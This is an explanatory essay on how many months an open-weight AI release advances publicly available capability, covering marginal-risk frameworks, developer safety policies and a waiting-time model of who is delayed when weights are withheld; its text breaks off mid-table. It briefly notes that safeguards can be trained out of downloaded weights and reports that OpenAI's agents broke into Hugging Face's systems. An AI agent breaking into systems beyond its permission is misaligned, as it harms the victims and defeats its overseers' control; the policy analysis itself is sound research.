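# How far a single open-weight release advances the AI capability anyone can obtain

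## What the question means and how an answer in months is defined

An open-weight release is the publication of an AI model's trained parameters, so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have all published language models this way, and OpenAI did so in August 2025 with two models under the name gpt-oss. Because nobody can recall the copies, developers and governments disagree about whether the most capable models should be released like this. Part of the disagreement is about timing. A release has a larger effect the longer it would have taken another developer to publish an equally capable model, which could be a few weeks or two years. The effect of a single release, in this sense, is that delay in months, and estimating it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the release.

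### What publishing the weights does

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output, so they hold whatever the model has learned, and they can be stored in a set of files. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing.

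Developers can share a model to different degrees. They can keep it entirely internal, offer it through an app, or offer it through a programming interface (API) that lets other people's software send requests. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. In all these arrangements the weights stay on machines under the developer's control, and the model counts as closed. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights. Some developers also publish the training data and code, which stricter definitions of "open source" require.

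Anyone who has a model's weights can use it without the developer. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for tying access to capability, such a user can retrain the model for another purpose, combine it with other models, alter or remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an agent with tools, and pass the result on. A licence may forbid some of this. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes permissive licences, which allow use, modification and resale, from custom ones that add conditions, such as a separate agreement for companies above a revenue threshold. Courts have yet to test many of these terms, and Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes that restrictions on use are hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore.

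A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, block accounts, correct faults or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to copies that have left its servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts a closed model, which outside evaluators found after release to be excessively sycophantic and to encourage self-harm, with gpt-oss-120b, which users download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A developer can patch or withdraw a closed model after such a finding, but OpenAI could not have taken back gpt-oss-120b after a similar one. Websites that host weights can delete them, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but anyone who kept a copy or finds one elsewhere still has the model. Thinking Machines, a company that argues for releasing models in stages,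 accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that release is irreversible.

An open-weight release cannot be undone, so the best capability available to the public never falls. This simplifies the measurement, because a release can change only how early each level of capability arrives.

### The public capability floor

The public capability floor is the best capability that anyone can obtain on a given date without a developer's permission. In practice, it is the capability of the best open-weight model. Refusals trained into the model do not lower the floor, because anyone with the weights can train them out.

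One common scale for measuring the floor is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates from dozens of benchmarks (standard tests). Other scales cover one domain, and the floor may be higher on some than on others. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026. It judged the model similar to a closed model from December 2025 in overall capability and to one from February 2026 in cyber capability. A release can therefore raise the floor on one scale but not on another.

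"Anyone" is an exaggeration. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between a model being available and being accessible, which also takes computing hardware, money and technical skill. They estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B locally with its weights stored at reduced precision takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices, before servers and electricity. Running it at the original precision with the longest inputs it accepts takes twelve chips, or $300,000. The largest models have since grown. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, reports that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators (chips of this general kind) for its Kimi K3, whereas the smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, as much as many laptops have.

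Users can also rent chips by the hour from cloud companies, or pay firms that run open models and charge by the amount of text. Both options cut the upfront cost, but a firm that runs the model can monitor use and refuse requests, as the provider of a closed model can. Skill is harder to rent, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the misuse risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The floor is defined as what a downloader with enough hardware and skill could do, so the effective floor is lower for a person with one laptop.

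### The advance

Take a capability level *c* on some scale. The advance at *c* is the date on which *c* would have become publicly obtainable without the release, minus the date of the release:

$$A(c) = T_{\text{without}}(c) - t_{\text{release}}$$

The definition applies to the levels that the release made public, from just above the old floor up to the released model's score. The advance is zero at or below the old floor, because the public already had those levels. The release did not directly provide any level above the model's score, though people may reach higher levels sooner by building on the model.

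In an invented example, the floor stands at 100 when a developer publishes a model that scores 110. If the developer had kept it private, rivals would have published a model at 105 two months later and one at 110 five months later.

| Capability level | Public with the release | Public without it | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or below | already | already | none |
| above 100, up to 105 | month 0 | month 2 | 2 months |
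| above 105, up to 110 | month 0 | month 5 | 5 months |

The same release has an advance of two months for one group of capabilities and five months for another. The longest advance is always at the released model's own level, because on a single scale a higher level cannot become public before a lower one. "The" advance of a release most naturally means this maximum, which is the time until an equal capability would have been public anyway. It is a generous figure, since the average over the ten points gained is 3.5 months. If the rivals' plans do not change, the floor is ten points higher than it otherwise would have been during the first two months, five points higher during the next three, and no higher after that.

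"Without the release" usually means that one publication is removed and other developers' plans stay the same. Removing everything that one company or country publishes is a different comparison and usually gives a larger answer. Suppose two developers publish models at 110 in the same week and nobody else would match them for five months. Each release has an advance of less than a week, because the other model would have been available, but together they have an advance of five months. Adding up the advances of single releases therefore doesn't give the effect of open publication as a whole, and a long run of releases with tiny advances can have a large joint effect.

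### Step, lag, holding time and substitutes

Several other quantities are confused with the advance. One is the *step*, which is how far a release raises the floor (ten points in the example). The step doesn't measure time. Rivals could need a year to match a one-point step if progress on that scale is hard, but only a week to match a ten-point step if a comparable model is ready for release. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI's own assessment of gpt-oss, uses a test of this type. OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity, compared it with existing open-weight models, and concluded that it "does not substantially advance the frontier". This finding describes the size of the step, but not how soon another developer would have taken the same small step.

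The *lag* is the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the closed model it equals. If a closed model had scored 110 seven months before the release in the example, the lag would be seven months, and if it had done so only one month before, the lag would be one month. The maximum advance would be five months in either case, because it depends on when the next open developer would have reached that score, whereas the lag depends on when a closed developer did. A short lag can accompany a long advance if one open developer stays close to the frontier and the others are far behind. People still quote lags most, partly because anyone with a table of scores and dates can compute them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its findings, gives the distance between open and closed models in both months and index points.

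The *holding time* is the time until another open-weight model matches a given release. Unlike the advance, it can be observed. It can stand in for the advance if the release did not affect when the matching model appeared, but releases often do. If a rival developer learned from the published model or trained on its outputs (distillation), the matching model arrived sooner than it otherwise would have, and the holding time understates the advance. A rival developer may also postpone a model that no longer looks impressive, or skip it and publish something better later, in which case the holding time overstates the advance. Because the error can go either way, a holding time needs some account of how the matching model came about.

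All of these definitions concern the public as a whole, but an individual or organisation may have a *substitute*, meaning another route to an adequate capability. Commey counts independent development, theft, leakage, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by competitors or foreign developers, and dates each actor's access by whichever route succeeds first. Adequacy depends on the task: a model may be adequate for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion. The number of months a release saves an actor therefore ranges from none, for a state that already has an equivalent model, to the full public advance, for someone who can only wait for the next free download. These months also help determine the *marginal risk* of a release, which is the risk it adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible.

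### Two views, and what could decide between them

On one view, a release gives people a capability only slightly sooner than they would have had it anyway. Several developers publish strong models and the cost of reaching any fixed capability keeps falling, so the next release would soon have offered the same capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the spread of open-weight models "inevitable and wide".

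The opposing view is that each frontier-class release, one close to the best models in existence, greatly increases the AI capability anyone can obtain. Few organisations can train such a model, fewer will give it away, and people who build on it increase that capability further. Arguments for keeping the most capable models closed, such as the one in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, depend on something like this being true, because losing control of one model matters much less if an equally capable one is about to be public.

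Nobody can observe when a capability would have become public without the release, so every estimate relies on indirect evidence. Arguments and formal models identify which quantities matter and for whom, but don't supply their values. Trends in training cost give a rough earliest date at which another developer could have afforded to match the release. They don't show whether anyone would have published a matching model. Benchmark records provide steps, lags and holding times, but only for the capabilities the benchmarks test.

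Historical cases can fill some gaps in the records by showing who matched a model, when, and how much those developers relied on the release itself. Two informative cases are the open copies of GPT-3, which OpenAI kept closed in 2020, and DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. Experiments on modified models measure how much fine-tuning and added tools enlarge a step after publication. Trials with users measure how much a model helps people with an actual task. Neither produces a figure in months, but both help in judging whether a given number of months is worth worrying about. Data on use, such as download counts and recorded misuse, show who took up the published weights and how soon.

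## The arguments for a small advance and for a large one

Few people who argue about open-weight releases estimate how many months sooner a release makes a capability available to anyone. Those who expect a small effect mostly argue that a release adds little to what people can already do. Those who expect a large one stress how much control the developer permanently gives up. Both arguments need an assumption about what rival developers would have done without the release to settle the timing.

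### The case for a small advance

The main text behind this view is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper of February 2024 by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and 23 co-authors from universities, companies and non-profit organisations. They were responding to studies warning that open models would help people run scams, spread disinformation or build biological weapons. Their objection was that such a study proves little unless it compares open models with closed ones, with search engines and with other existing tools. They proposed a framework for measuring marginal risk, which takes one kind of misuse at a time through six steps:

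1. Identify the threat, including how someone would carry it out, who that person is and what resources they have.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add, given that risk and those defences.
5. Judge how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
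6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast capabilities will improve.

Kapoor and his co-authors applied these steps to seven earlier studies and found the evidence incomplete in six of them. They said explicitly that this did not show the studies were wrong.

They reached different conclusions in their two worked cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searching for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had free tools and nobody had shown that malicious users were succeeding with open models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop or phone. The framework can therefore support either view, depending on the misuse.

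The finding on vulnerabilities is also dated. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that open-weight models can work through the early stages of a simulated attack on a corporate network. The simulation had no active defenders, so this is evidence of capability but not of successful crime.

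The US government developed a similar framework after an executive order of October 2023 required a report on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, collected 332 public comments for the report. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed weights, greater with large AI models than with smaller models and non-AI technology, and greater with future releases than with the weights already in circulation alone. NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions at that time nor ruled them out for the future. It recommended monitoring, including of the lag between closed and open models.

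NTIA also expected open models to show behaviour and performance similar to the leading closed models "within months or years". A lag of a few months would support the small-advance view and a lag of a few years would undermine it, so the estimate is compatible with most positions in the disagreement.

### The case for a large advance

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published in September 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that the risks of openly releasing some highly capable models likely to appear in the near future could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should consider other ways of sharing such models. Their examples of misuse included disinformation, phishing and attacks on critical infrastructure. Kapoor and his co-authors included the paper's treatment of cybersecurity among the six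 analyses they judged incomplete.

AISI makes a more recent and narrower case. It warns that a developer's means of detecting and stopping misuse are "lost permanently" once the weights are public. It adds that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders with access to the best closed systems time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same capability without safeguards. AISI estimated the gap in cyber capability at four to seven months.

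Permanence by itself does not make an advance large. If a rival would have published an equal model a month later, the release brought a permanent loss of control forward by only a month. Permanence does make a mistake more serious, because nobody can reverse a release that turns out to have come a year early. AISI's gap does not measure the advance either, because it is a lag. The strongest version of the large-advance view therefore combines irreversibility with the claim that few developers are able and willing to publish a replacement.

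### Would someone else have released it?

According to the replaceability argument, withholding a model achieves little because another developer will publish an equivalent. This argument works only if another developer is able to train such a model and willing to give it away soon. The replacement must also be as useful for the purpose in question, and its release date must not depend on whether the first model is released.

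Ability is probably the easiest of these to defend, because costs are falling and several companies train strong models. Willingness is harder to predict because it depends on business strategy. Meta announced in August 2026 that it would focus on open-weight models. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta released one, Muse Glimmer, and promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. A change of plan at one company can therefore add or remove a likely substitute.

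Even a probable replacement can leave a substantial expected advance. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a rival publishes an equal model in two months and a 30% chance that nobody does so for a year. The most likely advance is two months, but the average is

$$0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 12 = 5 \text{ months.}$$

In this example, someone else will probably release a comparable model soon, but assuming that they will understates the average effect of the release by more than half. Defenders of replaceability can answer that having more capable open developers makes long delays rarer. That is a good answer if the developers decide independently, but a weaker one if they all respond to the same chip shortage, regulation or safety scare.

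There is also a moral reply that does not depend on dates. NTIA measures risk against existing systems, but says that doing so does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model whenever equally unsafe ones exist. An estimate in months measures how much a release changed, but a developer may still think it wrong to be the one who publishes.

### The moving baseline

Marginal risk depends on what is already available, and each release changes that. Suppose developers treat an increase of less than five points on some scale of dangerous capability as insubstantial, and ten releases in a row each raise the publicly available level by four points. Every release passes the test, but together they raise the level by 40 points without anyone having to decide whether a 40-point increase is acceptable. The last developer may also publish a model that would have failed the test if the first developer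 had released it.

NTIA's third condition has this property, and NTIA gives a good reason for it. Governments cannot recall published weights, so a restriction can affect only future releases. Comparing a new model with a world without the earlier releases would overstate what withholding it could achieve. For example, Kapoor and his co-authors point out that people will go on misusing the image models already released to make sexual images, even if future ones have robust safeguards.

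The moving baseline therefore works for estimating what a single decision changes, but not for judging a policy of open publication over several years. A developer or regulator can use both baselines, comparing each release with the current floor and, at intervals, comparing the floor with its level on a fixed date. The fixed comparison can't show how many of the 40 points came from the ten releases, because some of them would have come anyway as cheaper training let more people build such models themselves.

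### If every developer reasons this way

A developer who believes that others will publish anyway has little reason to wait. If all developers believe this, they all publish, and their own decisions cause the spread of capability they thought was inevitable.

Suppose five developers will be ready to publish equal models at months 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9. The capability becomes public when the first of them publishes. If a set of developers *S* withholds for good, the delay is the gap between the earliest date among the rest and the earliest date overall:

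$$D(S) = \min_{j \notin S} t_j - \min_{j} t_j$$

| Developers that withhold | Month in which the capability becomes public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | none |
| the one ready at month 0 | 1 | 1 month |
| those ready at months 0 and 1 | 2 | 2 months |
| those ready at months 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 9 | 9 months |
| those ready at months 0, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 month |

Each developer can truthfully say that its own restraint would delay the capability by a month at most, but four of them together could delay it by nine. The last row shows why the four might not manage this. If one declines to join, the delay falls from nine months to one, and the others are still worse off for having waited.

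The usual reply is that coordination of this kind is unrealistic because the companies compete, work under different governments, and lose users to rivals if they wait. Kapoor and his co-authors list coordination among the problems that their framework identifies but does not solve. Unlike a single company, a government can bind several developers at once. But a US rule would not bind Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, so any delay would last only until the first of them was ready to release.

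Developers sometimes hold back, which is evidence against treating their releases as inevitable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped write, describes how the company cited dual-use risks when it released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access through an API, and finally it released the weights. Among closed developers, OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. An AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), attributes to OpenAI the collective-action argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, so several should adopt the same thresholds. That proposal concerns training more capable systems, not publishing weights. Z.ai and OpenAI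 each delayed a release individually, and neither case shows that a group of open-weight developers would wait together.

### Whether a few months matter

Someone can accept that the advance is short and still think it important, because a release that arrives three months early shortens the period in which only defenders have the capability by three months.

Suppose a closed model gains some ability to break into computer systems at month 0, an equal open-weight model is released at month 5, and without that release the next one would have appeared at month 8. If defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months, 31% are still vulnerable at month 5 and 16% at month 8, so the release doubles the number of targets available when attackers get the capability. If repairing half takes two years, the figures are 87% and 79%, and the release increases the number of targets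 by only about 9%.

A delay is still useful when repairs are slow. Where attackers can strike the same organisations repeatedly, a three-month delay means three fewer months of attacks, whatever defenders do in the meantime.

AISI's argument applies to defenders who have access to the best closed systems. Defenders without that access may get their first chance to use the capability themselves from an open-weight release, and NTIA lists finding and fixing vulnerabilities among the benefits of open models. An earlier release therefore helps some defenders as well as attackers. The balance probably varies by field. A company can install a software patch in a day, but stockpiling vaccines or changing how firms screen DNA orders takes much longer, so a few months of lead time would give less protection against biological misuse than against cyberattack.

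### Marginal-risk clauses in developers' safety frameworks

Some of these arguments have become company rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in version 2 of April 2025, classes models by how much they could contribute to severe harm in areas such as cybersecurity. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. A section headed "Marginal risk" covers the case in which another frontier developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, once it has rigorously confirmed what happened, on three conditions:

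- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause is narrower than the replaceability argument because it requires a confirmed event. A forecast that a rival is about to publish would not be enough. If the rival has already published the weights of an equally capable model, a second release does not advance the capability anyone can obtain, and the first condition is easy to meet. The third condition is harder to meet for an open-weight release, because users can remove most safeguards from downloaded weights. The clause therefore seems better suited to loosening restrictions on a hosted model than to justifying publication.

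Another provision works the same way without a public announcement. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a deployment are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, so a higher baseline could make the same safeguards look more adequate.

Fortune (2025) reported that the marginal-risk clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. OpenAI wrote the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom, and it prevents OpenAI from being less careful than the least careful developer. But if several companies adopted similar clauses, each could become only slightly more careful than that developer.

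In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new version may not include the clause.

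Meta uses a different baseline. Version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026) covers catastrophic outcomes that are "net new", meaning that nobody could currently cause them with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. Its main cyber scenarios likewise compare cost and time with what would be feasible without frontier AI. This baseline excludes rivals' models, so their releases do not make Meta's own model look safer. But it also means that Meta could withhold a model whose equal is already free to download, which would do little for public safety.

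Rivals' models may still affect whether Meta rates a model "critical", its highest risk level. One way for a model to reach that level is to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario that Meta cannot mitigate, and it arguably does not do so if a rival's model has the same ability. The level below, "high", requires only that a model could contribute substantially to a threat scenario, and Meta also does not deploy models at this level until safeguards reduce the risk. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it tests what an adversary could achieve by training the model further in the dangerous field.

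### The November 2026 framework for open-weight models

Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in the rules. The framework applies to models whose risky capabilities approach or match the frontier. Developers would weigh together the settings in which people will run the model, the people who might misuse it, and the capability that a well-resourced group could extract by modifying it. A release crosses the threshold when the combined danger exceeds what society's defences can absorb. Because the developer of an open model loses control of deployment, a capability that is tolerable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one.

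The outcome is one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights in full. In the yellow zone, it releases the model in stages or to approved users. In the red zone, it suspends the release. Modified versions count too, so a model is green only if the risk remains acceptable after someone removes its refusals.

Concordia AI and Z.ai accept the marginal-risk argument in part. They say that a model which merely reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, and they scale testing to a model's distance from the closed frontier, with the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for models beyond it and simplified checks for models well below it. They also warn that, as the baseline moves, small increases in risk can add up across releases that each look acceptable. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the accumulated change calls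 for a different threshold, but do not say how large a change should count.

Scaling a release's tests to its distance from the closed frontier can miss a large advance in openly available capability. Suppose the best open developer trails the closed frontier by ten months and every other open developer trails it by twenty. If those distances hold, each of the leader's releases brings openly available capability forward by about ten months, yet it may qualify for light checks because it is ten months behind the closed frontier. Also comparing each release with the best model already available for download would identify such cases.

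### What evidence has to settle

Most of the disagreement comes down to a few premises that evidence can test, at least indirectly.

| Premise | What would favour a small advance | What would favour a large advance |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer could have trained an equal model | The cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly, and many organisations can pay it | Only a few companies can afford it for a year or more |
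| Another developer would have published it | Open-weight models of equal capability usually appear within weeks | One release often stays ahead of all others for many months |
| The replacement did not depend on the release | Rivals had models in training beforehand | Rivals copied the methods, built on the weights or trained on the outputs |
| The tested model represents what users can achieve | Later modification adds little, or adds as much to older open models | Modification adds a great deal that older models cannot match |
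| The relevant people could not get the capability otherwise | Closed services, theft or their own models already give it to them | They depend on free downloads and can run the model |

How much a month helps defenders is also an empirical question, but the answer affects how much an advance matters, not how long it is.

The right comparison depends on who is deciding, and evidence cannot settle it. A developer choosing whether to publish one model can reasonably take its rivals' plans as given, but a government that could influence several developers should consider what they would do together.

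## A model of who is delayed when weights are withheld

A release saves some actors many more months than others because actors have different substitutes for the weights. Whether withholding the weights makes people safer therefore depends on which actors it would delay the longest.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out this idea for AI research. They were responding to a dispute that began in 2019, when OpenAI delayed publishing the full weights of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. They asked whether a potential attacker would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, which they call counterfactual possession, and whether the attacker could apply it once it was public. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the published work but not to produce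 it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight helps strong groups that had narrowly missed it, while trained weights help people who could not have paid for the training. The same questions apply to defenders.

Shevlane and Dafoe didn't put numbers on any of this. Commey does, in a model that gives each group its own waiting time.

### Actors and waiting times

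The model starts with a laboratory that has already built an AI model useful for both attack and defence, and must decide how to release it. Three groups matter:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for another route if the laboratory withholds the model.
- Opportunistic misusers have few resources and mostly act only when a capable model is free and easy to obtain.
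- Distributed defenders, such as open-source maintainers and small utilities, produce protection but may have no quick alternative.

If the laboratory withholds, an adversary or defender waits a random time *T* for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that the chance of finding one is constant over time, at a rate λ per year. In a short interval *dt*, someone who is still waiting finds a substitute with probability λ*dt*. The probability *S* of still waiting therefore shrinks in proportion to itself:

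$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\lambda S, \qquad S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \text{average wait} = \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The waits follow an exponential distribution. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of 12.6 and 17.1 months. Immediate release would remove these waits, so on average each group would get the capability that much sooner. The median waits are shorter, at about 9 and 12 months, because a few very long waits pull the averages up.

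Someone with several independent routes to a capability gets it through whichever succeeds first, so their rates add. In an invented example, an adversary might expect a rival's release of an equally capable model at a rate of 0.50 a year, theft at 0.30 and access through a reseller at 0.15, for a total of 0.95. Closing down the resellers lowers the total to 0.80 and lengthens the average wait from 12.6 months to 15. But within a single route, an actor who needs the weights, the chips and working software must wait for the last of them.

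### What a release adds after a year

Let *q* be the useful capability that the model gives an actor. If the laboratory releases it now, the actor has *q* from the start. If not, the probability that the actor has found a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λt), so the expected capability is *q* times that probability. The release adds the difference:

$$\Delta C(t) = q - q\left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right) = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

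The release therefore adds *q* times the probability that the actor would still have been waiting. If *q* is 1 for everyone, the gains after one year are as follows.

| Group | Rate λ per year | Chance of a substitute within a year | What the release adds at one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic misusers | near 0 | near 0 | nearly 1 |

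On these figures, the release helps defenders more than it helps the adversaries people worry about most, because more of those adversaries would have had the capability anyway. It helps opportunistic misusers most. The last row illustrates why Shevlane and Dafoe warned against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers.

Whether adversaries or defenders gain more depends on the time horizon. In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful to adversaries (*q* = 1.10) than to defenders (0.95). Adversaries gain more at any horizon shorter than about seven months, but at one year defenders gain slightly more (0.47 versus 0.43).

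Commey also gives cases in which release favours adversaries. If defenders find substitutes quickly (λ = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (λ = 0.2), a release adds 0.82 to adversaries and 0.22 to defenders after a year. Advocates of withholding usually have this situation in mind. Even when adversaries find substitutes faster (λ = 2) than defenders (λ = 0.5), a model five times as useful for attack as for defence adds 0.68 to adversaries and 0.61 to defenders.

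### A head start for defenders

A laboratory can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This is one form of *differential access*, which means shaping access to favour defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes differential access for cybersecurity but accepts that adversaries can still use open models just behind the frontier, steal advanced ones or build their own.

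In Commey's model, a head start works only if defenders deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes. Suppose defenders finish deployment at a rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at λ, and the window lasts τ years. The chance of success is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda)\tau}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries when there is no time limit, and the bracket is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. If defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries take three months (λ = 4), defenders finish first within a one-year window with probability 0.11. An unlimited window would give the same probability to two decimal places, because adversaries would almost always have finished first.

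Commey's baseline is more favourable to defenders, who deploy in under five months on average (μ = 2.5). The chance of success is then 60% for a six-month window and 70% for a year. It rises only to 72% at 1.72 years, the length that maximises welfare in the baseline, so the later months must bring other benefits, such as postponing opportunistic misuse. These figures are optimistic because the formula leaves out leaks, fixes that don't work, slow rollout and defenders whom the laboratory didn't select.

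The deployment rate probably varies more between kinds of misuse than between defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often fix a software flaw in weeks and send the fix out automatically. They contrast this with a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by phone. That attack relied on people recognising each other by voice, which nobody can fix with an update.

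Commey's model is recent and seems to have drawn no published reply. The closest alternative, an earlier model in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), is much more favourable to head starts. In its game, defenders must find a flaw, build, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it, while attackers need only find the flaw and write an exploit. Giving both sides a better AI model therefore doesn't help defenders much. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defenders' welfare hardly changes. For each of four successive pairs of models, giving defenders the newer one first was the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks.

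The two results differ largely because Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers have only the previous generation of model, and no other route to the new capability, until the window closes. At Commey's baseline rate, an adversary has a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days, and at a rate of 4 the chance is 84%. The 168-day window also depends on an assumed cost of delay and on success rates that Landolt and colleagues obtained from five expert personas played by a language model. They present the window as a strategy rather than a precise duration.

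They cite one encouraging case, in which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reportedly used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before any public release. Mozilla controls its own code and can update its users' browsers, so it is close to the best case for a high deployment rate.

### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares four policies: controlled access through the developer's own service, a defender-first window followed by publication, immediate open weights with default safeguards, and immediate open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy's welfare score adds up its benefits over time, then subtracts harm and a one-time loss because nobody can recall published weights. Harm grows faster than the capability gap between adversaries and defenders, and opportunistic misuse adds to it. Skilled users can remove safeguards, but safeguards still help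 because Commey assumes they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse.

In the baseline, the scores are −1.07 for the defender-first window, −1.11 for open weights with safeguards, −1.46 for controlled access and −1.96 for minimally restricted weights. The units are arbitrary, so only the order is meaningful, and the first two scores are close.

Commey tested how much the order depends on the inputs by repeating the comparison for 2,048 evenly spread combinations of values for eleven of them, within ranges chosen for the test. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.8% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 32.1%, controlled access in 15.9% and minimally restricted weights in 8.2%. Commey then narrowed and widened all the ranges.

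| Best policy | Narrow ranges | Reference ranges | Wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 6% | 16% | 30% |
| Defender-first window or safeguarded open weights | 93% | 76% | 53% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 1% | 8% | 17% |

Controlled access is best almost five times as often with the wide ranges as with the narrow ones. Each policy's share is the fraction of the chosen region where that policy is best, not the probability that it is right. An analyst who prefers either extreme can therefore make it look more or less reasonable by changing the region.

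Within the reference ranges of Commey's model, controlled access is best in 26% of combinations in the quarter where adversaries find substitutes most slowly and 11% in the quarter where they find them fastest. It is best in 1% of the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38% of the quarter with the most. In this model, the case for withholding depends more on people who have no other route to the capability than on how fast sophisticated adversaries can find one. In a revised version, Commey also varies the size of the benefits and concludes that the benefits and the one-time losses affect the ranking as much as the speed of substitution does.

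### A rival's release reaches everyone at once

Commey counts a rival's open release among the routes to a substitute, but it differs from theft or private development because everyone gets it on the same day. To separate the two, let *g* be the rate at which rivals publish an equal open-weight model and *p* an actor's rate through private routes, so that λ = *g* + *p*. The gain from a release becomes

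$$\Delta C(t) = q\,e^{-gt}\,e^{-pt}$$

The first exponential is the chance that no equal open-weight model has appeared by time *t*. It is the same for every actor and expresses the replaceability argument. The second depends on the actor's own alternatives. Opportunistic misusers have almost none, so their gain after a year depends mainly on whether a rival developer has released an equal open-weight model by then.

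| Average wait for an equal open-weight release | Rate *g* per year | What a release adds to an opportunistic misuser at one year |
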